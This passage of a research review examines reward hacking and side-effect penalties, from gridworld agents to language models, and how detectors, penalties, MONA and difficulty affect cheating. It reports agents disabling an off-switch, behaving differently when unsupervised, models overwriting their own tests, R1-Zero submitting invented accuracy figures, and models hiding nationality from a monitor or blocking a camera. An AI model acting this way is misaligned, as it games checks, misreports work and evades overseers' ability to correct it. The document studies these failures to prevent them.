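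The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch, because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce an agent's abilities.

It also matters what the agent compares its action with. Each choice that researchers have tried has a known fault.

| Comparison | Example of the fault |
|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent blocks a moving pallet, because the pallet's movement counts as a change |
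| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to be destroyed |
| The world if the agent skips only this action | The agent has no reason to close a door it opened, although the wind may knock over a vase |

Turner and colleagues use the third comparison, which removes the incentive to put the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss the door example, in which people would want the agent to undo an earlier action. They conclude that the field needs, but has not found, a comparison that separates good undoing from bad. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If a car's controller does nothing on a highway, the car will probably crash, so the comparison treats a crash as normal. *Penalizing side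 effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests comparing with a sensible default, such as following the road, but notes that such defaults are hard to define for general tasks.

The penalty can also stop the agent from completing its task. In the small grids, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer collect auxiliary reward and the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. With Turner and colleagues' usual setting of 0.67, finishing is still worth 0.33, but above λ = 1 the agent never finishes. Lindner and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever small actions have large and unpredictable effects, because a penalty strong enough to prevent real harm would also discourage all action.

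### A larger test

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. A hidden score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that the reward ignores. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, using a single auxiliary reward that a network derived from randomly collected images of the game. The table compares the results with those of the same training algorithm without a penalty.

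| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state protected the green patterns better on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task, where the grid changes by itself, the agent trained with this penalty usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation took about 8 hours of computing per run instead of 6. Its agents also stopped moving when λ was high enough.

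Here an added penalty improved behaviour because it measured something that the main reward had left out. The agents sometimes earned more task reward too. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also acted as shaping, but they didn't test this. The method helps little when the main reward is a poor proxy for the task itself. For example, a boat that circles a lagoon for points barely changes what it could do next, so the penalty for circling would be small.

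### Observed and hidden reward

The crate task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tasks on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each task has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance score. In the crate task, the observed reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The hidden score also deducts 5 if the crate ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

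In another task, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile that carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can tell which. It should behave the same way in both, but the observed reward favours the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. Two deep learning algorithms of the time maximised the observed rewards quite well but scored poorly on the hidden ones. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had a way to handle a reward it couldn't observe.

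Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these tasks into text and trained language models on them. They used GRPO and four Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards, with no comparable gap between them. Training opened one:

| Task | Model size | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
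| Absent supervisor | 7 billion | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent supervisor | 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |
| Boat race | 7 and 14 billion | About 22 | About 0 |

The first row describes two of three runs; the third made little progress. In the supervisor task, the hidden reward also rose, because the models learned to reach the goal. Training therefore widened the gap between the training reward and the hidden reward without making the models worse.

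The boat race is a small version of CoastRunners. The model earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction around a track, and the hidden score measures progress around it. The trained models kept stepping on and off a single arrow. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps with no training on the task and earned an observed reward of 24, slightly more than the trained models' 22. So looping on one arrow earned no more observed reward than completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the looping to exploration. They say the models found the nearby reward at once, and GRPO reinforced that behaviour before any attempt had completed a lap.

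Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether finer credit assignment would help. GRPO gives every action in an episode the same credit, but a variant called GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. GiGPO attributes the same reward more precisely, so it is a fairly direct test of the complaint that credit from a single score is too coarse. On the supervisor task, the models learned the same shortcut, which makes sense because the shortcut does earn more observed reward and finer credit only identifies it more precisely. They report this comparison for one other task but not for the boat race, where they suspected that coarse credit was part of the problem.

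Other changes didn't help much either. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, and a longer record of past moves made no difference. A bonus for more random word choices had no useful effect when small and produced incoherent text when large.

The other task used to test GiGPO is set on an island surrounded by water. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode so that they stopped losing 1 point per step, much as the simulated wolf learned to hit the rock. In this task the observed and hidden rewards are identical, and reaching the goal scores far more than drowning, so the reward was correct, but the models failed to maximize it. Finer credit assignment didn't fix this failure either, though one run of the largest model did learn to reach the goal.

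### How far small environments can be trusted

Leike and colleagues present their grids as minimal checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment. Passing is weaker evidence of safety, because details can change with scale. In Turner and colleagues' first grids, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well but four or eight worked worse, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

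The experimenters also choose which reward to call the "true" one. In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues take the point of view of a patient who can't afford much treatment. Cost is the true reward and health risk is the proxy, so a policy that spends more on insulin to prevent emergencies counts as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, so the same policy could count as hacking in one paper and success in the other.

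*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a boat race in which the safe policy earns an observed reward of 10 and the policy labeled "hacking" earns −5. Choosing the second policy would be a mistake even by the observed reward, so it wouldn't be reward hacking in the usual sense.

A model can get a good hidden score by accident. In one of the text gridworlds, a tile marked "I" sometimes shuts the model down when it steps there, and the safe behaviour is not to disable this mechanism. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score of 41, but Çağatan and Zhao found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the "I" for an item to collect and walked into it.

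## Experiments that change when a language model is rewarded

A direct test of whether final-score rewards cause reward hacking would train one language model twice on the same tasks, give the same total reward at different times, and count the hacks in each run. The closest experiments make slightly different changes. Some grade a finished answer more finely, some score its intermediate steps, and one limits how far back credit for a result is assigned.

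### Partial credit for a failing program

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems in their environment where an answer can overwrite its own tests. They did not prompt the model to cheat or train it on examples of cheating, and it answered without writing out any reasoning first, but it still learned to exploit the loophole. Some of its fake test functions did nothing, some printed the test cases without checking them, and others contained wrong tests that matched the model's wrong solution.

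The researchers did ten training runs with their usual all-or-nothing reward for passing the tests and ten with partial credit. With partial credit, a program that passes seven of ten tests gets 2.1 of the 3 points.

Partial credit made little difference. Cheating took over slightly later with partial credit, but the delay wasn't statistically significant, and cheating rates at the end of training barely differed. Models first cheated about as early under both rewards, so the delay came after the first cheat.

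Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 cheats in a run received a smaller advantage under partial credit, and they attribute this to the higher average reward. A higher average can't be the whole reason, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group with one cheat and 15 failing programs that all compile:

| What the 15 failing programs achieve | Cheat's advantage |
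|---|---|
| No partial credit | 3.87 |
| Partial credit, and each passes half the tests | 3.87 |
| Partial credit, and five pass no tests, five pass half, five pass nine-tenths | 1.32 |

Partial credit helps only when the failing programs differ from one another. In the last row, the programs that pass nine-tenths of the tests get an advantage of 1.06, so training also reinforces honest programs that nearly succeeded. But the cheating program still gets the highest reward in the group, so training keeps making cheating more likely. This is consistent with partial credit delaying reward hacking without lowering its final rate.

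The graded reward also made answers grow suddenly in two runs, one of them in an environment without the loophole, until every answer hit the length limit. The researchers never saw this with the all-or-nothing reward. They suspect that partial credit sometimes ranked these broken answers above shorter, partly correct ones, and that GRPO's known bias towards long failing answers added to the effect.

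### Why hard problems produce more cheats

Changing the problems affected hacking more than changing the reward did. Before training, the model succeeded on 20% of its attempts on the standard problem set and 49% on an easier set of the same size. Without monitoring, the model ended up hacking in every run on the standard set and in 60% of runs on the easier set. Hacking also began an average of 70 steps later on the easier set.

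Wong and colleagues continued the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps to check whether hacking was only delayed, and the hacking rates hardly changed. Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs where a monitor penalised suspected cheating, although the models often learned to evade the monitor.

GRPO's formula suggests why. Suppose that k answers in a group of n earn the full reward, honestly or not, and that all the others earn the same lower amount. Each successful answer then has an advantage of

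√((n − k)/k).

This is why a lone cheat in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, and one beside eight honest solutions only 0.88. All successful answers in a group get equal advantages, so the cheat also has to share the positive reinforcement with the honest ones. Averaging over the possible numbers of honest solutions gives the following for one cheat among 16 answers:

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Cheat's average advantage | Cheat's average share of the positive reinforcement |
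|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 3.5 | 86% |
| 1 in 5 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 13% |

If no answer in a group succeeds, all the rewards are equal, which makes every advantage zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. So if the model can't solve a problem, training reinforces none of its answers until one succeeds by cheating.

This calculation is consistent with the difficulty result but doesn't prove what caused it. It suggests a narrower version of the final-score explanation, in which an all-or-nothing reward on hard problems makes honest success rare, and any rare success, honest or not, is strongly reinforced. Easier problems reduced the hacking without making the reward arrive earlier, so the rarity of honest success seems to matter more than how late the score comes.

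A model may also fail to learn if it rarely earns the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes an experiment that rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of writing the quotation made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it. A smaller model that started with about a 0.5% chance never learned. At those starting rates, a group of 16 answers would include at least one rewarded answer 43% of the time for the larger model and 8% of the time for the smaller one.

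The researchers also tried rewarding closeness to the quotation, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to reach it. They conclude that a dense reward can teach a behaviour that the model almost never produces at first, provided the reward is accurate. Like partial credit for programs, their closeness score grades a finished answer. It helps because it distinguishes bad answers from slightly better ones, but it would not reduce the reward for cheating.

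### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Process rewards, which score the steps of a solution, are meant to catch mistaken steps and lucky guesses that a final score misses. Uesato and colleagues studied step-by-step feedback on mathematics in 2022. The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* released PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on whether individual solution steps were correct. A network trained on such judgements is called a *process reward model*.

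These models were useful for choosing the best of many finished solutions, but much harder to use as a training reward. According to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 listed these models among its unsuccessful attempts. *Stop Summation* also cites that report on the danger that a model will learn to exploit a learned scorer.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K. It achieved the best average score so far on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. They then used it to train Qwen models on mathematics and examined how the models exploited it.

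Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, and positive credit makes a step more likely. The invented example below applies this to an answer that begins with three sensible lines of planning and then gets the solution wrong. The figures don't include the comparison with other answers.

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
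|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, line 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Planning, line 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Planning, line 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Solution, line 1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Solution, line 2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Solution, line 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Training on summed scores encourages the planning and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. The real models learned to plan at length without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum of the current and later scores, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. A bad step then counts against the steps before it, and a model can't build up a high total by adding more high-scoring steps.

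Switching from sums to minimums had a large effect. Runs that used sums collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 their average benchmark score had dropped from 39.5 to about 30. With minimums, the best model trained only on process rewards reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Training with process rewards also needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

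But hacking returned at step 270. The process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every experiment that used process rewards alone. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each line using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless line can't reflect whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a reply with one harmless line has no bad step to lower its score.

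In another case, the formula that compared an answer with the rest of its group penalised answers for having more steps. The model learned to write its whole answer as a single step, which left no separate steps to judge.

Cheng and colleagues fixed the empty replies by adding a reward for correct final answers on 800 of their 8,000 problems, and training remained stable. This is the reverse of what the final-score explanation would predict, since a few outcome rewards kept a process reward from failing. The outcome reward wasn't enough by itself, though, because runs that combined it with summed process rewards still collapsed at step 25.

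The combined method also had the highest benchmark average, 53.3, but nearly all of the improvement came from one competition, AMC23. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0 for the combined method, 45.4 for process rewards alone and 45.3 for final-answer rewards alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about stability than about mathematical ability.

When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, one run collapsed within five updates, after the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the final-answer checker accepted as correct. Withholding the reward from repetitive answers didn't help much, because the model then produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

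### Better task scores are not a measure of hacking

Two experiments from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about dense rewards, but both measured how well the models did their tasks and neither counted hacks.

In Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, a model answers questions by querying a database. It first selects the columns it needs and then writes the query. The sparse reward for the selection pays only if the model picks exactly the set of columns that successful queries for that question have used most often. The dense reward gives partial credit:

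share of a successful set that the selection covers − 0.5 × share of selected columns that no successful query used.

The model answered 63.6% of a standard set of questions correctly before reinforcement learning. Training with the sparse reward raised this to 65.3%, while the dense reward lowered it to 62.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that partial credit may have led to reward hacking, in which the model made selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete. Alternatively, they suggest, the dense reward may have interfered with learning to write queries, the harder skill. The same network made the selections and wrote the queries, and for much of training the dense reward's updates were about twice as large as those for writing queries.

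The dense reward formula has a loophole. Suppose some successful queries used the columns *name* and *city*, while others used *name*, *county* and *state*. A model that selects all four columns gets the maximum dense reward, because its selection covers each successful set and includes only columns that some successful query used. The sparse reward for the same selection is zero. It is unknown whether the trained model exploited this, but the two rewards measured different things. Both were given only after the model had finished its selection.

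*FLARE* (2026) reports that dense rewards improved agents that fix problems in software repositories. A small reward model labels each step of an attempt as safe, a trivial error or a critical error, and a formula converts the labels into scores. The training reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the repaired program passes its tests. With this reward, the agents' average pass rate on four benchmarks was 41.2%, compared with 37.8% when the reward depended only on whether the program passed its tests.

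This design keeps the outcome in the reward. It averages the step scores instead of adding them, so an agent can't raise its reward just by taking more steps of the same quality. But every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, calculated after the attempt has ended. The step scores therefore give training more information about each attempt's quality, but they don't reward any step earlier. The pass rate would also rise if an agent learned to trick the tests, so the gain in pass rate doesn't show whether hacking rose or fell.

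### Removing credit for later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed which actions get credit for rewards rather than the rewards themselves. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with the reward for the current step. That reward includes an *approval* score from an overseer, who judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still pursue long-term plans, but training reinforces only steps that the overseer can recognise as sensible.

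The method targets hacks that need at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model turned a request into ten tests and then wrote code, which earned a reward for passing those tests. A second language model had scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. An invented example shows the opening this leaves:

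| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training makes a model more likely to write trivial tests because they make the next reward easier to earn. MONA gives the model no extra credit for them. In the experiment, which had ten runs of each method, models trained the ordinary way learned to write trivial tests. They earned more reward during training than the MONA models, but their programs did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

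In a second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

Models trained the ordinary way avoided the monitor and still scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, because they had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. One teacher had almost no money left after expenses. The summary praised her finances when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that her margin was extremely low when the researchers changed only that word to "English". Changing the nationality greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinary models but did not affect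 that of the MONA models, which scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

Both methods received the same rewards in these experiments, including one for the first step. Rewarding an intermediate step therefore did not prevent hacking when that step could still earn credit for what came later, but removing the later credit did. This supports Uesato and colleagues' earlier argument for judging each action by itself. By contrast, giving credit more precisely did not stop the shortcut in the text gridworlds, because the shortcut still earned credit for the reward it led to.

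The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval score. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried having a fixed copy of the model finish the job and using the copy's reward as the approval score for the summary. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that conveyed nationality led the copy to better decisions.

The researchers varied the agent's foresight in a third environment, a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score with both boxes. For example, if the intended route takes 5 steps and blocking the camera takes 12, they earn 0.95 and 1.88. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, while fully short-sighted agents with good approval scores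 pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval scores noisy, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some degree of foresight let agents do the task well without learning to block the camera.

MONA can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. An agent trained this way would have been unlikely to learn AlphaGo's Move 37, which human experts at first mistook for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The fake test function in Wong and colleagues' environment is one such hack, because the model writes it as part of a single answer. To prevent it, designers would have to split the answer into smaller steps and judge each one reliably.

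In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first and to keep MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Reward timing during training might also affect how finished models behave. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step tasks, such as processing data, searching logs or speeding up a program. Each task could be solved honestly, but its environment also allowed shortcuts. One task was to train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file and invented figures.

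R1-Zero exploited such shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, more than any other model in the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, did so in 0.6%. The gap was similar in all four groups of tasks, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers.

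Thaman describes this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploitation, but not as a test of reinforcement learning alone, because the two models' training differed in many ways after the shared first stage. The comparison is even weaker evidence about the timing of rewards, because a model receives no reward while it learns by imitating examples, so there is no earlier reward to compare with R1-Zero's later one. R1-Zero may cheat more because its training checks were easy to fool, because it had seen fewer examples of acceptable work, or because it had much more practice at getting results by any available means.

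Results from the other models are inconclusive. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 exploited shortcuts in 11.8% of cases and its more conventional GPT-4o in 0.9%, which follows the DeepSeek pattern. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited shortcuts on the standard tasks, although their training also included reinforcement learning.

The benchmark is more informative about factors that Thaman changed while keeping the models the same. All 13 models exploited shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, where the same shortcuts were available. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%. Honest solutions to these versions typically took 23 actions instead of 12. Difficulty has a similar effect during training, but these models were no longer learning, so the GRPO calculation can't directly explain the increase.

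Stricter checks and tighter control over which files the models could read cut the average rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly stayed at about 83%. A comparable experiment on timing would require training R1-Zero again from the same base model, with the same checks and the same total reward, but giving part of that reward earlier.

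## Experiments that add penalties to language-model training

A penalty adds a term to the reward but usually doesn't change when the model receives it. Developers of language models mostly use penalties to keep answers short or to discourage answers that a detector flags as hacks. In both cases, they have to decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to the reward for a correct answer.

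### Charging for length

Models that reason in writing often produce much longer answers than a problem needs. Length is a simple thing to penalise, because a program can count tokens exactly. The plainest version deducts a fixed amount λ for each one:

reward = [correct] − λ · (number of tokens)

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test of this reward on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, with λ = 0.005. After 50 steps of GRPO, the average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4. Accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still went up:

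before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

With this penalty weight, using 49 fewer tokens raises the reward as much as a gain of 24.5 percentage points in accuracy, so the model's reward rose even though its accuracy fell by 18.3 points. The error was in the weight, since the tokens were counted exactly.

Lowering a length penalty's weight has a limited effect, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version that penalizes only correct answers, with a small factor meant to keep length from dominating. If all the answers to an easy problem are correct, and half have 100 tokens and half have 120, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, however small the penalty. Correct and incorrect answers also get +1 and −1, respectively, when half the group is correct. The paper reports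 that simply adding a length penalty to the reward often hurts performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem.

*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the lost accuracy to poor optimisation rather than to the length penalty itself. Its only penalty is to cut answers off at a length limit, but it also normalises rewards over a whole batch and makes other changes to training. The method shortened outputs by over 70% and was more accurate than all earlier methods. The right penalty strength is still hard to guess, because *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that it varied with the model and the method. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), rewarding short answers sometimes made outputs longer.

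### When honest work pays better than a hack

To penalise hacks, a trainer needs a detector that checks each answer and flags suspicious ones. The trainer can then lower a flagged answer's reward or exclude the answer from the update.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from a standard result in the economics of enforcement: a penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In Wong and colleagues' environment, where a program can overwrite its own tests, the gain depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Let s be that success rate, P the penalty, d the chance that the detector flags a hack, and f the chance that it flags an honest attempt. If every program compiles, the average rewards are:

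hack: 3.5 − dP

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − fP

Honest work pays better when

(d − f)P > 3(1 − s).

Wong and colleagues calculate the case of a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90% of the time. A hack is then worth 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking took off, so an honest attempt is worth 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. Wong and colleagues describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 must also include false alarms on honest failures, because the value would be about 1.45 if only correct attempts could set off the detector. Both values are higher than the 0.8 for a hack.

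But that is an average, and GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, an honest attempt and a hack are both worth 0.8. On a problem that it never solves, an honest attempt is worth only 0.2, and a hack is clearly worth more. With the same detector, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 to remove the advantage of hacking on such problems.

Less accurate detectors need larger penalties. One detector Wong and colleagues used was a *probe*, a small network that reads the model's internal activations. They trained it on examples of deception from other tasks, then measured how well it recognised hacks in the coding environment at three sensitivity settings. The penalties in the table follow from the formula above.

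| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed if 35% of honest attempts succeed | Penalty needed if none succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Probe, strict | 13% | 1% | 16 | 25 |
| Probe, standard | 51% | 10% | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Probe, sensitive | 88% | 40% | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | None works | None works |

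The sensitive probe flags 40% of honest answers as hacks, but it requires the smallest penalty of the three probes because it catches many more hacks. Wong and colleagues likewise recommend detectors that catch most hacks, even if they raise many false alarms.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) derives similar conditions from a model of training as natural selection. A penalty larger than the reward can remove cheating only if the detector flags cheating more often than honest work. In one of his examples, the penalty would have to be more than 8.7 times the reward to remove the kind of cheating that the detector is worst at catching.

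Unsolvable tasks also pose a particular problem in Hochberg's model, because honest work on them earns nothing. If the penalty only takes away the reward for a detected cheat, almost any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile. He suggests two other remedies. One is to repair the flaw, so that cheating earns nothing even if undetected. The other is to reward the language model for reporting that a task cannot be solved, and to check some of the reports.

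Suppose that a correct solution is worth 0.7 to a model after subtracting the effort it takes, and that cheating is worth 0.3 after penalties. Reporting that it can't solve the task earns the model 0.4, but the developer checks half of these reports and gives no reward for false ones. If the model's estimated chance of success is zero, reporting is worth 0.4, which is more than cheating. If the estimate is 100%, reporting is worth 0.2 on average and solving the task is worth 0.7. At every estimate in between, either reporting or attempting a solution is worth more than cheating. However, reporting is the best option whenever the estimate is below about 44%, so the model will give up on some tasks it could have solved.

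### Why a bigger fine may not help

A person can't be fined more than they can pay. Gans and Holden point out that an AI developer has no such limit and can in principle deter misconduct with rare checks and enormous penalties, as long as evidence of the misconduct survives and the agent can't learn in advance when checks will happen.

GRPO's rescaling removes much of this freedom. The table shows a group of 16 programs. Fourteen fail, one solves the problem, and one is a hack that the detector catches.

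| Treatment of the hack | Hack's advantage | Honest solution's advantage | Each failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Penalty of 6 | −2.83 | +2.83 | 0 |
| Penalty of 12 | −3.68 | +1.44 | +0.16 |
| Penalty of 24 | −3.83 | +0.80 | +0.22 |
| Dropped from the group | None | +3.74 | −0.27 |

Raising the penalty beyond a certain point does little more to discourage the hack. It mostly weakens the reinforcement of the honest solution, and training starts to favour failed programs because they are not the hack.

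The limit is stricter when a hack is the only answer that could succeed. If the detector misses the hack, its advantage is +3.87. If the detector catches it, any penalty above 3 makes its advantage −3.87, regardless of the penalty's size. Ignoring false alarms, training then discourages the hack on average only if the detector catches more than half of such cases. Occasional checks therefore can't discourage hacks while they are rare, however large the penalty, but once a group contains many hacks, a very large penalty can outweigh several misses.

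*TAP* (2026) reports the same limit for agents that can either check before acting or act directly. Acting directly usually succeeds and earns slightly more reward than checking first, but it occasionally does harm. Groups of attempts in which nothing goes wrong contain no penalty, so they keep training the agent not to check. When the researchers multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, violations fell in some cases, but the agents did not check more often.

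All of these calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but a policy can also learn to satisfy an imperfect detector instead of the designers' intent. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase the agent's total reward after penalties, training can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what the designers want. Further training may then reduce safety, and Baum argues that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the problem.

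### What the penalties achieved

A perfect detector nearly eliminates reward hacking in the test-overwriting environment. The same researchers ran a first benchmark in December 2025, with three runs per method. Models trained without any intervention hacked 79% of test problems. Penalizing the answers that a perfect detector flagged as hacks reduced this to about 0%, and dropping those answers from training reduced it to 0.9%. Both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

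Dropping an answer from training avoids reinforcing it but doesn't discourage it. Some answers tried to overwrite the tests but failed, or overwrote them and solved the problem anyway. The detector didn't count these as hacks, so they stayed in training, and such attempts became more common. If the detector is imperfect, training also reinforces the hacks it misses, and nothing counteracts this because detected hacks are dropped rather than penalized.

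The 2026 experiments, with ten runs per method, used more realistic detectors and had much worse results. Wong and colleagues penalized answers flagged by the probe or by another language model acting as judge, but most runs still ended in hacking. After training, coding performance was slightly below the untrained model's with the probe and slightly above it with the judge. Models trained without the loophole did far better than either. The standard probe's penalty was too small by the formula above, so its failure is unsurprising.

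The simulated detectors, which make mistakes at random, suppressed hacking as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. By the formula, a 70% accurate detector with a penalty of 3 leaves hacking worth 1.4 and honest work worth 0.65, so random errors alone shouldn't have deterred hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that whether a detector's errors form a pattern matters more than how many errors it makes before training. For example, four judge models scored about the same on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones tended to hold up better during training. Models solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

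A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment suppressed the hacking. The hack has to happen before a probe can be trained on it, so this method can prevent the same hack in a rerun but not one that uses an unfamiliar loophole.

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct program. The lightest penalties did not reduce hacking. Heavier ones did, but when the penalty was double the reward and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong programs. Dropping flagged answers avoided some of the side effects of training against a probe, but models still learned to hack, and dropping them had no benefit when judges did the flagging. No method with a realistic detector fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

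Better-designed penalties helped in two other environments. In one, a model answers patients' medical questions, half of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. Agreeing with a doctor's reference answer earns 1, and agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5. Whether the second strategy is suboptimal, as Wong and colleagues call it, depends on the model's ability. Before training, this model gave the right diagnosis a quarter of the time, so it would average 0.25 by trying and 0.5 by agreeing with a wrong suggestion. With more sensitive detectors, easier questions and a stronger model as the judge, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole.

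In the other environment, the model writes short biographies, and the faulty reward counts the amount of detail twice. The model learned to invent facts, which raised its detail score to 0.96 out of 1 while the share of correct facts fell to 0.11. A strong judge with a low threshold eliminated the hacking, cutting its rate by 86 points, but the best probe cut it by only 9. The intended reward, which weights detail, correctness and quality equally, is also flawed. Few readers would prefer a biography in which nine in ten facts are false, yet the penalty made the biographies worse by this measure, with hacking models averaging 1.46 and models trained with the best judge averaging 1.25.

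### Cleaner starting data

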